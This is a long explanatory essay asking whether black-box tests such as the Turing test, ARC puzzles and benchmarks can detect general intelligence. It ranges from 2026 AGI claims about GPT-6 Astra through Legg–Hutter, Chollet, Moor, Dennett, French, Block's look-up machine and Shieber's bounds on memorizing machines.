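# Can Black-Box Tests Detect General Intelligence?

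## What an intelligence test is asked to detect

A black-box test evaluates a system using only its inputs and outputs, not its inner workings. The best-known one for machines is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through text alone. Puzzle sets, IQ-style questions and benchmarks (standard collections of tasks) are also black-box tests. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether any such test can reveal general intelligence, the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including ones the system was not prepared for. Part of the difficulty is that intelligence is a construct, something people infer from test results because they can't observe it directly.

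The argument became public in September 2026. On the 3rd, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (artificial general intelligence). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X. In his post, which Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) printed in full, he gave the number of Nvidia chips behind the model and then wrote "AGI has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has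 Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Both men had definitions of AGI available. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Information Age pointed out that the company has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans". Nvidia and Huang once defined it as top-tier scores on professional examinations. In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a benchmark that Roytburg, in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), noticed was missing from the September post. Among researchers' proposals, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divides that into ten domains, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. A model could meet one of these definitions and fail another, for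 example by topping every bar examination without ever founding a company. Brockman conceded in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that AGI is "almost this blurry thing".

A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither statement had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on one of office automation. Nobody had run some of the proposed tests on Astra, and the society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous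 question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, while Astra formalised and verified it. Among the proposals, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage came closest to setting a pass mark. They had listed ten very different tasks and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

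### Turing's game

The mathematician Alan Turing faced the same lack of an agreed definition. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" but does not try to answer it by defining "machine" and "think". Turing argued that if common usage fixed the meaning of those words, an opinion poll would settle the question, which he considered absurd. Leaving each user to decide whether Astra qualifies is somewhat like holding that poll. Turing instead replaced the question with a game.

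A man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) first play the game without a machine. C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. They communicate by typed messages so that C can't identify them by their voices. C might ask X how long his or her hair is. A wants C to answer wrongly and may lie. B wants to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but typing that she is the woman helps little because A can type the same thing.

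A machine then takes A's part, and Turing asks whether C will decide wrongly as often as when a man played A. To do well, the machine must deceive C as often as the man did. Turing replaces the question of whether a machine can think with whether it can do this.

Most later writers use a simpler version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sets out. The interrogator knows that one of two hidden players is a machine and the other a person, and has to find out which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to help the interrogator. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The encyclopedia treats these figures as part of a forecast, though many people have since taken them for the pass mark. It treats the percentage,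 the time allowed and the number of exchanges as settings that a tester can change. A report that a program "passed the Turing test" means little unless it gives these settings, and that includes reports of the trials that researchers have since run on language models.

There is also some confusion about what passing the test is supposed to establish. In his interview with Stratechery, Brockman described the paper as offering a definition: if people cannot tell the machine from a human, "we'll define that machine as intelligent". On that reading the test cannot be wrong, because being intelligent just means passing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a more modest claim to Turing, that if a machine can hold up its side of the conversation, we have good grounds to suppose it is intelligent. Such evidence can be misleading, and anyone who relies on it needs to say what it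 is evidence for.

### Two definitions of the target

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took informal definitions that experts had given of human intelligence, extracted the features they shared and turned the result into mathematics. In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

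Here π is the agent, defined only as a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed so far. An environment μ is anything that returns observations and rewards in response to actions. Rewards represent goals, much as an animal trainer uses food to convey a task that can't be explained in words. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

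K(μ), the complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so one that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore dominate the total, but no finite list of them accounts for all of it. Υ(π), the agent's intelligence, is the sum of all the weighted rewards. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment, so practical tests can only sample environments. The weights also vary somewhat with the choice of programming language.

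François Chollet, the computer scientist who devised the ARC series of puzzle tests, judges intelligence less by skill than by how little experience a system needs to acquire it. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, applies this idea in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, where it says a system has AGI if it can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Suppose two people play chess equally well, one after fifty games and the other after fifty thousand. A test of playing strength cannot distinguish them, because it does not measure how much practice they needed, which is what matters most under Chollet's definition.

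The choice of definition affects how much a black-box test could ever show. Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on an agent's behaviour, so the tester's problem is generalising from a few environments to all of them. Chollet's definition also depends on how much practice the system had before the test, which can't be determined from its answers. ARC Prize addresses this by building small games that have no instructions and require only the most basic knowledge, and by counting the actions a player needs. About 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline. In its most favourable conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The count reflects experience within the game but leaves out anything Astra learned in training that made the game easier to learn, so the test depends heavily on the games being new in ways that prior training doesn't help with.

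### Two kinds of ignorance

People who distrust these tests often say that nobody really understands what is going on. They may mean either of two things.

They may mean that nobody understands the machine. Engineers can build a machine that works without being able to say how, as Turing expected. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admits to the game any machine "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors", because they built it largely by experiment. This fairly describes a modern language model, which gets its abilities from training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Commercial secrecy leaves outsiders knowing even less. Brockman would not discuss Astra's architecture with Stratechery, and in the runs where Astra did best, ARC Prize's testers could not read the reasoning that the model carried over from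 one request to the next.

Or they may mean that nobody understands why a high score on the test should go with intelligence. Legg and Hutter open their paper with a remark by the psychologist R. L. Gregory that there are innumerable tests of intelligence, yet "no one is quite certain of what intelligence is", or even of what the tests measure.

Each kind of ignorance can occur without the other. Programmers know exactly how a chess program wins by brute-force search, but people were wrong to think that playing chess demanded intelligence. They had earlier made the same mistake about memory and arithmetic items, which Legg and Hutter also mention and which any computer can do easily. Human IQ testing is nearly the reverse case. Nobody can fully explain how a brain completes a pattern of shapes, but IQ scores are stable over a person's life and predict success at school. The tests evidently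 measure something, even if experts disagree about whether to call it intelligence or a part of it.

A story Brockman told Stratechery illustrates the difference. A month before a deadline, one of OpenAI's models had found a number of improvements to the design of a new chip. The engineers could spend the month working out what the model had done or have it look for more improvements, and they chose the second. They had little need to understand the details because they had written the design so that they could verify it, and they knew what the verification established. We have no such verification for general intelligence, so what we don't know about the machine matters more.

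Astra's scores are therefore not worthless just because nobody can explain how Astra works. Nobody can fully explain how a mathematician's mind works either. Even with a complete description of Astra's mechanisms, someone would still need a view about which mechanisms count as intelligent to decide whether Astra is.

### The test as a detector

Psychologists use the term validity for the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A tape measure gives consistent readings of head size, but those readings are not valid measures of intelligence. The same score can also support one conclusion well and another poorly. Astra's best result on ARC-AGI-3, 99.9%, is good evidence that it can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. It is much weaker evidence of general intelligence, and ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.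 The score also depends on the test setup, meaning the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools. With a different setup, Astra's best result was 62.7%.

Legg and Hutter indicate why it is hard to show that an intelligence test for machines is valid. Testers can check a children's IQ test against later success at school, but it is much less clear what to check a test for animals against. Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by number of offspring.

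An intelligence test can be treated as a detector, like a medical screening test, to work out how much evidence a pass provides. This is a simplification, because intelligence comes in degrees and someone has to choose the level above which a system "has" it, which Huang and Brockman did not do. Two numbers then describe the detector. The hit rate is the share of systems with general intelligence that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of systems without it that pass.

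If 1% of 10,000 systems have general intelligence, a test with a hit rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 10% will pass 95 of the 100 systems that have it and 990 of the 9,900 that lack it. Only 95 of the 1,085 passes, about 9%, are genuine. If half of the 10,000 systems have general intelligence, the same test yields 4,750 genuine passes and 500 false ones, so a system that passes has a probability of about 90% of having general intelligence.

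The odds after a pass equal the odds before it, multiplied by the hit rate and divided by the false positive rate. Here a pass multiplies any starting odds by 9.5. With the hit rate held at 95%, the result depends heavily on the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Probability after a pass, starting from 1% | Probability after a pass, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 66% |
| 10% | 9% | 90% |
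| 1% | 49% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99.9% |

Some of the disagreement over Astra may come from different starting points. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. Someone who starts from Walsh's view and someone who starts from Brockman's could agree on every score and error rate and still reach opposite verdicts, without either making a mistake.

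The rule also helps sort two old complaints about Turing's game. The first is that the game is chauvinistic, since an intelligent being might be unable to chat with us, or too honest to pretend to be human. This complaint concerns the hit rate, and a low hit rate does little to weaken a pass as evidence as long as false positives are much rarer still. The second complaint is that the game is too easy. ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s, struck some ordinary users as intelligent for long stretches. This complaint concerns false positives, so it bears directly on what a pass shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Turing's interrogator is forewarned and that the machine must succeed over many trials. Both conditions should lower the false positive rate, but the encyclopedia gives no figure for it.

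Nobody knows the false-positive rate for tests of general intelligence. Medical researchers measure this rate by testing people known from other evidence to be healthy and counting how many test positive. The equivalent here would be a large, varied collection of systems that everyone agrees lack general intelligence and that resemble the ones people will want to test next. It is hard to agree on which systems qualify while the definition of general intelligence remains unsettled. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that there is "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" for judging Astra. It is also hard to keep the collection similar to the systems being tested, because developers keep building new kinds, often with the best-known tests in mind. A rate measured on last year's systems may therefore not apply to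 this year's.

Adding more tests may help little, because their errors may not be independent. If they were, passing two tests like the one above would raise a probability of 1% to about 48%. But a system may pass by narrow means, without using the general ability the test is meant to detect. If the same narrow means works on both tests, the second pass adds almost no evidence.

There are three views on what to conclude from a test while its false positive rate is unknown. The first is that a sufficiently demanding test is enough, because a machine could not plausibly pass it by narrow means. The second is that no score justifies a verdict until someone can explain the mechanism that produced it. The third is that people may trust an instrument before they understand it, provided they have validated it, especially against cases where they already know the right answer.

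## The view that passing a demanding test is good enough evidence

The case for trusting a demanding test usually starts from how we judge other people. We conclude that they have minds from what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. If behaviour is good enough evidence about a person, then anyone who rejects the same evidence about a machine should give a reason. The philosopher James Moor argued this way in 1976, as Kaas (2023) recounts in *Transcendence*. Moor wrote that our knowledge of other people's thinking "has an inductive basis", meaning that we generalise from what we observe, and he thought it odd to hold machines to a higher standard. A critic who applied the higher standard to everyone would have to doubt that anybody else thinks.

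### Do we judge people by their answers?

Mark Halpern rejects the premise in *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis. He thinks we accept any human being as a thinker on sight and use conversation only to judge how well the person thinks. Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher, had asked how we can be sure that other humans think, and suggested that we unconsciously run something like Turing's test on them. Halpern replies that the test compares an unknown thing with a known one, a human being, so if humans are unknown too, we have nothing to compare the machine with.

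Halpern is probably right that we don't interview strangers before granting that they have minds. But this habit can rest on evidence that people no longer review. Everyone has met thousands of creatures that look human, and nearly all of them could talk, plan and answer back, so appearance is a reliable guide. Behaviour can still outweigh appearance, as one of Halpern's own examples suggests. He writes that if a person only echoed and reshuffled our words, we might conclude that brain damage had taken away their ability to think. In Kaas's example, appearance is no help. If an alien passed the Turing test and we knew nothing else about it, we would probably not deny that it could think.

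The reply to Wilks is weaker. A tester can use people as the standard of comparison without first proving that they think, because both sides of the argument already agree that they do.

### Moor's inductive reading

Moor treated passing the Turing test as evidence of thinking that later evidence can outweigh. This avoids the problem with treating a pass as the definition of thinking, or as a logical guarantee of it, which is that a single imaginable counterexample would refute either claim. Philosophers have one in the look-up machine, which finds a stored reply to the conversation so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Moor's example of a machine that passes, after which the judges learn that a person was operating it by remote control. They would have to withdraw their verdict, but it was reasonable when they gave it.

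Kaas sets out the distinction that Moor relied on. Moor accepts that evidence about a machine's insides might overturn the conclusion that it thinks. He rejects the much stronger claim that nobody may draw the conclusion without such evidence, because people draw it about one another all the time.

On this reading, a critic has to show that unintelligent machines do pass demanding tests, or would do so fairly often, or else find something suspicious about the particular machine that passed. A false positive rate above zero isn't enough. Smoke machines show that smoke without fire is possible, yet smoke is usually still good evidence of fire. Someone who follows Moor can therefore hold both of the attitudes that Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, considers well founded although they seem to contradict each other. One is that the test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient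 condition for intelligence. The other is that if a machine really passed a full test, only "our orneriness" would make us deny that it was intelligent.

*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* points out that this reading describes intelligence only as some property that success in the game indicates. Moor was content with that. In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), he again defended the test as inductive and denied that it was an operational definition, which would equate intelligence with passing the test. But without some other way of recognising intelligence, it is hard to say how strongly success indicates it.

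Kaas agrees with most of this but disagrees with Moor about how much ground a conversation covers. Moor objected to describing the Turing test as only one test, calling this "a misleading numbers game", since a judge can use it to examine a wide variety of activities, directly or indirectly. Kaas replies that a pass supports only the narrower conclusion that the machine has a certain kind of intelligence, and that we should want more evidence before saying it thinks like a human. His example is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, which plays chess, Go and shogi intelligently but cannot pass the Turing test. But a pass would mislead us about general intelligence only in the opposite case, where a machine conversed well under hard questioning but was inept at nearly everything else.

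### Dennett's quick probe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended what he calls the quick-probe assumption, which his essay *Can Machines Think?* (2004, first published in 1985) attributes to Turing. The assumption is that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. On this view, a short conversation can replace a very large number of tests.

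One of his sample questions is a joke. An Irishman finds a genie who offers him two wishes. He asks for a pint of Guinness and is delighted to see the glass refill itself as he drinks. When the genie asks about the second wish, the man says he'll have another one of these. The interrogator asks the hidden player to explain the story and say whether anything in it is funny or sad.

A child could manage some sort of answer, but answering takes a surprising amount of knowledge, almost none of which is stated in the story. A glass that never empties already holds more beer than anyone can drink, so a second one is nearly worthless. Wishes are scarce, and a genie could have granted something far better. The player has to notice that the man misses this and that the listener doesn't. It also helps to know the stereotype about the Irish and drink, which might be a reason to dislike the joke. Whether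 the story is sad depends on what a person might reasonably want out of life.

The joke has been in print for four decades, so a modern language model may have been trained on it and on Dennett's commentary, and a good explanation of it now proves little. But an interrogator can easily change the joke. If the man has a thirsty brother at home, a second glass becomes a thoughtful present, and a player who has only memorised the usual explanation will get it wrong. The builder of a narrow machine has to prepare for every such variation, because the interrogator needs to find only one that the builder missed.

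Dennett also described a quick test for a great city. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles (fish dumplings) for lunch. A city that offers all of these almost certainly offers much more, though they aren't what makes it great. The test works mainly because small towns don't try to cheat, which they could do by hiring some musicians, athletes and a cook and borrowing a painting.

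AI companies do prepare for tests, and a published list of tasks makes this easier. The ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage proposed have this weakness, although preparing for ten very different tasks is much harder than hiring an orchestra, as a city could in Dennett's example. An open conversation has no list of tasks to prepare for. The quick-probe assumption is still an unproven claim about what builders can achieve, and Dennett did not prove that only a general method could survive open questioning.

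### Which conditions carry the weight

Dennett's argument covers only an unrestricted conversation with someone who is trying to expose the machine. He had seen how far real tests could fall short of that during his three years as chair of the committee for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest. In the foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), he describes the experience as "alternately amusing and frustrating".

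According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program called PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in a very small trial in 1991. An unintelligent machine might pass such a trial by luck, or by using a trick that works on most people. Repeating the test makes a lucky pass less likely. If the machine has a 30% chance of getting past any one judge, and the judges' errors are independent, its chance of getting past four in a row is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Repetition helps much less against tricks. If the 30% is instead the chance that the builder has found a trick that fools everyone, the machine's chance of getting past every judge stays at 30%, however many judges there are.

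Exposing a trick requires a judge who knows where to look. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) discusses Dennett's 2023 contrast between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In friendly conversation, an ordinary person chats with the machine and either cannot tell it from a human or isn't interested in trying. In aggressive probing, an expert runs a sophisticated experiment to look for features of intelligence that the machine lacks. Rapaport would rather ask whether a system has consistently passed many Turing tests with many judges, and he thinks it is a mistake to ask whether it has passed "the" Turing test.

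Turing's sample conversation is closer to a friendly test than a demanding one. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the hidden player declines, saying that it never could write poetry. The interrogator then moves on to a sum. Halpern criticizes Turing for this because a few follow-up questions about poetry might have been decisive, which is also a good reason for judges to ask such questions.

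Open topics matter most in making a test demanding, because the builder can't know what to prepare. Expert judges come next, because an open format helps little if the judge asks trivial questions. A longer test leaves time for follow-ups, although an hour of small talk may reveal less than five minutes of hard questions. The encyclopedia also counts the skill of the human player, whose answers the judge compares with the machine's.

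### Seagulls and aeroplanes

The psychologist Robert French agreed that any machine that passed the Turing test would have to be intelligent, but he thought the test virtually useless. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he imagines a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there try to define flying and fail, because moving through the air would include a thrown pebble, staying up would include a balloon, and having wings and feathers would include penguins. They settle on a test instead, in which one radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks the supposed flying machine. The philosophers may try any experiment they like, and the machine passes if they can never tell which is which.

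Anything that passes the Seagull Test can certainly fly, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail it. It is a test for flying the way a Nordic seagull does, and French thinks the Turing Test is similarly a test for being intelligent the way a human is.

To show how strict the test could be, French proposed what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people acquire by living. In one, players rate "Flugly" from 0 to 10 as a name a child might give a favourite teddy bear. The word suggests "ugly" but also "snugly" and "cuddly", and people find a slightly ugly toy endearing, so the name seems rather good for a teddy bear, though terrible for a glamorous film star. The interrogator puts fifty to a hundred such questions to a sample of people beforehand, then to the two players, and picks as human the player whose ratings are closer to the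 sample's average. No dictionary lists "Flugly", and French believed that only something that had experienced the world as we do could answer such questions as people do.

A test this strict would rarely pass a machine that wasn't intelligent, but it would also fail almost any intelligence that isn't human. French was writing long before language models, though, and a model trained on vast amounts of human writing can pick up many of our associations without having had the experiences behind them. Judges at UC San Diego took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, though they were not using French's polling method. If text alone can supply enough of these associations, the test is easier than French thought, and a pass would not show that the machine had experienced the world as we have, which is what he thought it would show.

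In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also uses a bird analogy for the Turing test, but he makes a different objection, that a definition of intelligence should separate form from function. He says the test amounts to claiming that anything indistinguishable from a bird must fly, which is true but doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. An aeroplane designer needs to measure lift and calculate how much the machine needs to take off. Yudkowsky imagines the Wright brothers working instead from a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon, with marks for wingspan.

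This is a serious objection to using the test as a guide for engineers, but a weaker one to using it as evidence, since a person can see that something flies without knowing about lift. Mixed results are harder to interpret. If French's philosophers saw their first aeroplane, they would notice that it didn't flap its wings or dive for fish, but they couldn't tell whether either failure mattered. Testers have much the same problem with a machine that does some things far better than people and others worse.

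### The 2026 claim and the replies

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four UC San Diego researchers whose fields range from philosophy and linguistics to machine learning. They tried to say which failures count against general intelligence, and concluded that current language models already have it. According to Johnson's account for the university, they argued that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike design or superhuman ability. They said it does not require a working body either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

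They argue by analogy with how we judge intelligence in other people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that with other humans "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads". They describe increasingly demanding levels of evidence rather than relying on a single test. The first level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They say the best models have reached both. They see no reason to demand the last level, revolutionary scientific discovery, of a machine, because few humans reach it.

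Other people reached similar verdicts that month. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, praised the *Nature* comment and proposed judging AI by what it does rather than what it "is". The essay *AGI is Here* judged two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, against the criteria its author would have given in 2018, which included novel reasoning and planning actions nobody had envisioned. Using earlier criteria is a sensible way to avoid raising the standard as AI improves, although a standard reconstructed eight years later is weaker than one written down at the time.

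One of the comment's arguments depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. Critics often object that language models need far more examples to learn than a child does. The four reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays just as well as one who took one year. The two do play equally well, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

*Nature* also published replies, including one by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, mainly argues that developers can train for benchmarks, so high scores need not carry over to the real world, and that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Some of their evidence about what AI can't do is already out of date. They played down AI's mathematical results as proofs of isolated problems, some of them obscure, but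 the proof on Navier–Stokes does not fit that description.

Their point about different processes does not depend on the date. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people and could then do so with new ones, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly. They also cite a comparison in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently.

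Both examples show that matching answers on one task can hide large differences. But the researchers could tell the people and the models apart by how they behaved when the evidence was poor, without examining any mechanism. A pigeon would also quickly fail Dennett's conversation test. These examples are good reasons to reject easy tests, and Dennett would have agreed.

Another reply is that the comparison with people fails. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built language models and know their operating principle, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In Vannacci's view, that principle is enough to explain what the models do, so we need not suppose that they are intelligent. To establish general intelligence, Vannacci would want evidence that the known mechanism could not fully account for a system's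 behaviour.

It is hard to see how any machine could meet that standard, since its mechanism produces everything it does. The same reasoning would seem to count against people if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it predicts them well. Bergen, one of the comment's four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems.

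In a response on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case than Halpern for treating people and machines differently. He argues that we infer intelligence as the best explanation of what someone does, and that this inference should use everything we know, including that a human being produced an answer without secretly consulting a phone. He compares this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that something grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have spent a long time making convincing imitations and that you may be looking at one. He would more readily credit an alien with intelligence, even one made of silicon, because it would presumably have evolved rather than been built by a large team of engineers.

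Moor could accept nearly all of this. A person is very likely to be intelligent, so a conversation needs to add little evidence. The initial probability is lower for a machine, and its makers' efforts to produce humanlike text make a false positive more likely, much as smoke is weaker evidence of fire in a theatre, where it may be a stage effect. The sensible response would be to use a harder test or to be less confident after a pass.

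Maudlin goes further, answering "No, of course not" when another commenter asked whether good enough performance could ever persuade him by itself. He pointed to the look-up machine, and added that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the four researchers deny. Maudlin holds that a system is intelligent only if it produces its answers in a way appropriately similar to ours, though he concedes that we don't yet understand how we produce ours.

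## The view that no verdict is possible without knowing how the machine works

Maudlin's look-up machine argument comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who published it in 1981. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defends a doctrine Block calls psychologism, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing behind it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every situation, including situations that never arise, and one could still be fully intelligent while the other had no intelligence. By intelligence Block means having thought or reason, so the question is whether a machine thinks, not how clever it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often call the look-up machine a knockdown objection to the Turing test.

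### Block's argument

Block accepts two old complaints about Turing's game, that judges may reject an intelligent machine and that they are easily fooled. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to ELIZA, the program he had written. Block therefore removes the judge and argues against a stronger, purely behavioural definition of intelligence.

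1. Suppose that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks whatever. Block says "capacity" so that the definition covers people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid.
2. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite.
3. A large and clever team with plenty of time and money could in principle list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
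4. A very simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.
5. Whatever the judge types, the list contains a sensible way to continue. The machine therefore has the capacity described in step 1, and by that definition it is intelligent.
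6. But all the machine does is match sentences against a list. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.
7. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a machine produces its replies.

Step 6 is the most open to dispute. Someone could say that any machine's intelligence belongs to the people who built it. Block replies that if engineers gave a machine the means to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is although our parents produced us. The look-up machine is different because if it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that conversation and put it on the list.

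Block doesn't say what kind of processing would be enough for intelligence. He says his machine lacks "richness" and wishes he could say more about what that is. He doesn't think he needs to, since we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive even if we have no better one. He also doesn't require a machine to work as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals, and whose psychology turns out to be very different from ours. He says it would be crude human chauvinism to conclude that they weren't intelligent.

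Block concludes that some ways of producing sensible replies disqualify a machine. This is much weaker than the view that nobody may reach a verdict before understanding the mechanism. Someone could accept all seven steps of his argument and still agree with Moor that a good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence until there is some reason to suspect that the replies come from a list.

In John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to produce replies that pass for a native speaker's. Searle argues that neither the man nor the whole system understands Chinese. His argument is about understanding, and it leaves open whether such a system could have general intelligence.

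### How big the list would have to be

Block describes a second version of the machine that needs less storage. It holds one reply to each thing the judge might say, arranged as a branching tree. If the judge can choose among a million sensible remarks at every turn, the machine needs 10^6 replies for the first turn, 10^12 for the second, and a million times as many for each turn after that. By the fourteenth turn, which two people exchanging short remarks can reach in a few minutes, it needs 10^84, about ten thousand times the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80).

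A million is a low estimate. In an objection he raises against his own argument, Block assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, a figure he calls "utterly arbitrary", and that an hour's test contains about a hundred of them. This gives 10^1500 possible conversations. Even if the tree branches only at the judge's fifty sentences, it needs 10^750 replies.

Shieber used numbers like these to defend the test. He compared it to an interactive proof, a technique from theoretical computer science in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by asking unpredictable questions, and can calculate how likely a false claim would be to pass.

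One of his examples involves two large networks of thousands of points joined by lines. Someone claims that the networks are different, not one network drawn in two ways, which is very hard for the questioner to check directly. She secretly picks one, redraws it with the points shuffled, and asks him which one it came from. If the networks differ, someone who can tell them apart will always answer correctly, but if they are the same, he can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

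Shieber applies similar reasoning to conversation. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to at most half of all possible lines of questioning, and judges choose k of these lines at random. The chance that it replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred lines and 1 in 10^27 for a thousand. A good score on the sample is therefore strong evidence about how the machine would do in conversations the judges didn't try. Real judges don't choose their questions at random, but Shieber points out that a judge who builds on earlier answers may expose a weak machine sooner.

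A memorising machine has to store replies for all those other conversations too. Shieber estimated how long it could last by assuming that the observable universe could store at most 10^200 bits, a very generous limit. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each further character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. The universe would be full after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. The exact storage limit matters little, because even 10^1200 bits would extend the conversation to only about 800 words.

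Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also considers how long a reply takes to arrive. A list that fills the universe is useless if the right entry is billions of light years away. In the accompanying calculations, Shieber finds that a memorizing machine could last at most about 27 seconds, even if every smallest meaningful unit of space could hold a bit. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds. His summary for general readers, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), calls a test that short "no Turing Test at all".

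The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues from the same table that a computer could in principle pass a test of any fixed length, because the table is finite. Anyone who thinks that computers can't pass must therefore argue about resources, meaning how quickly the time and memory required grow as the conversation gets longer. The table grows exponentially, from 10^60 branches for ten turns to 10^120 for twenty. A program whose time and memory grew with the square of the length would need only four times as much when the conversation doubled.

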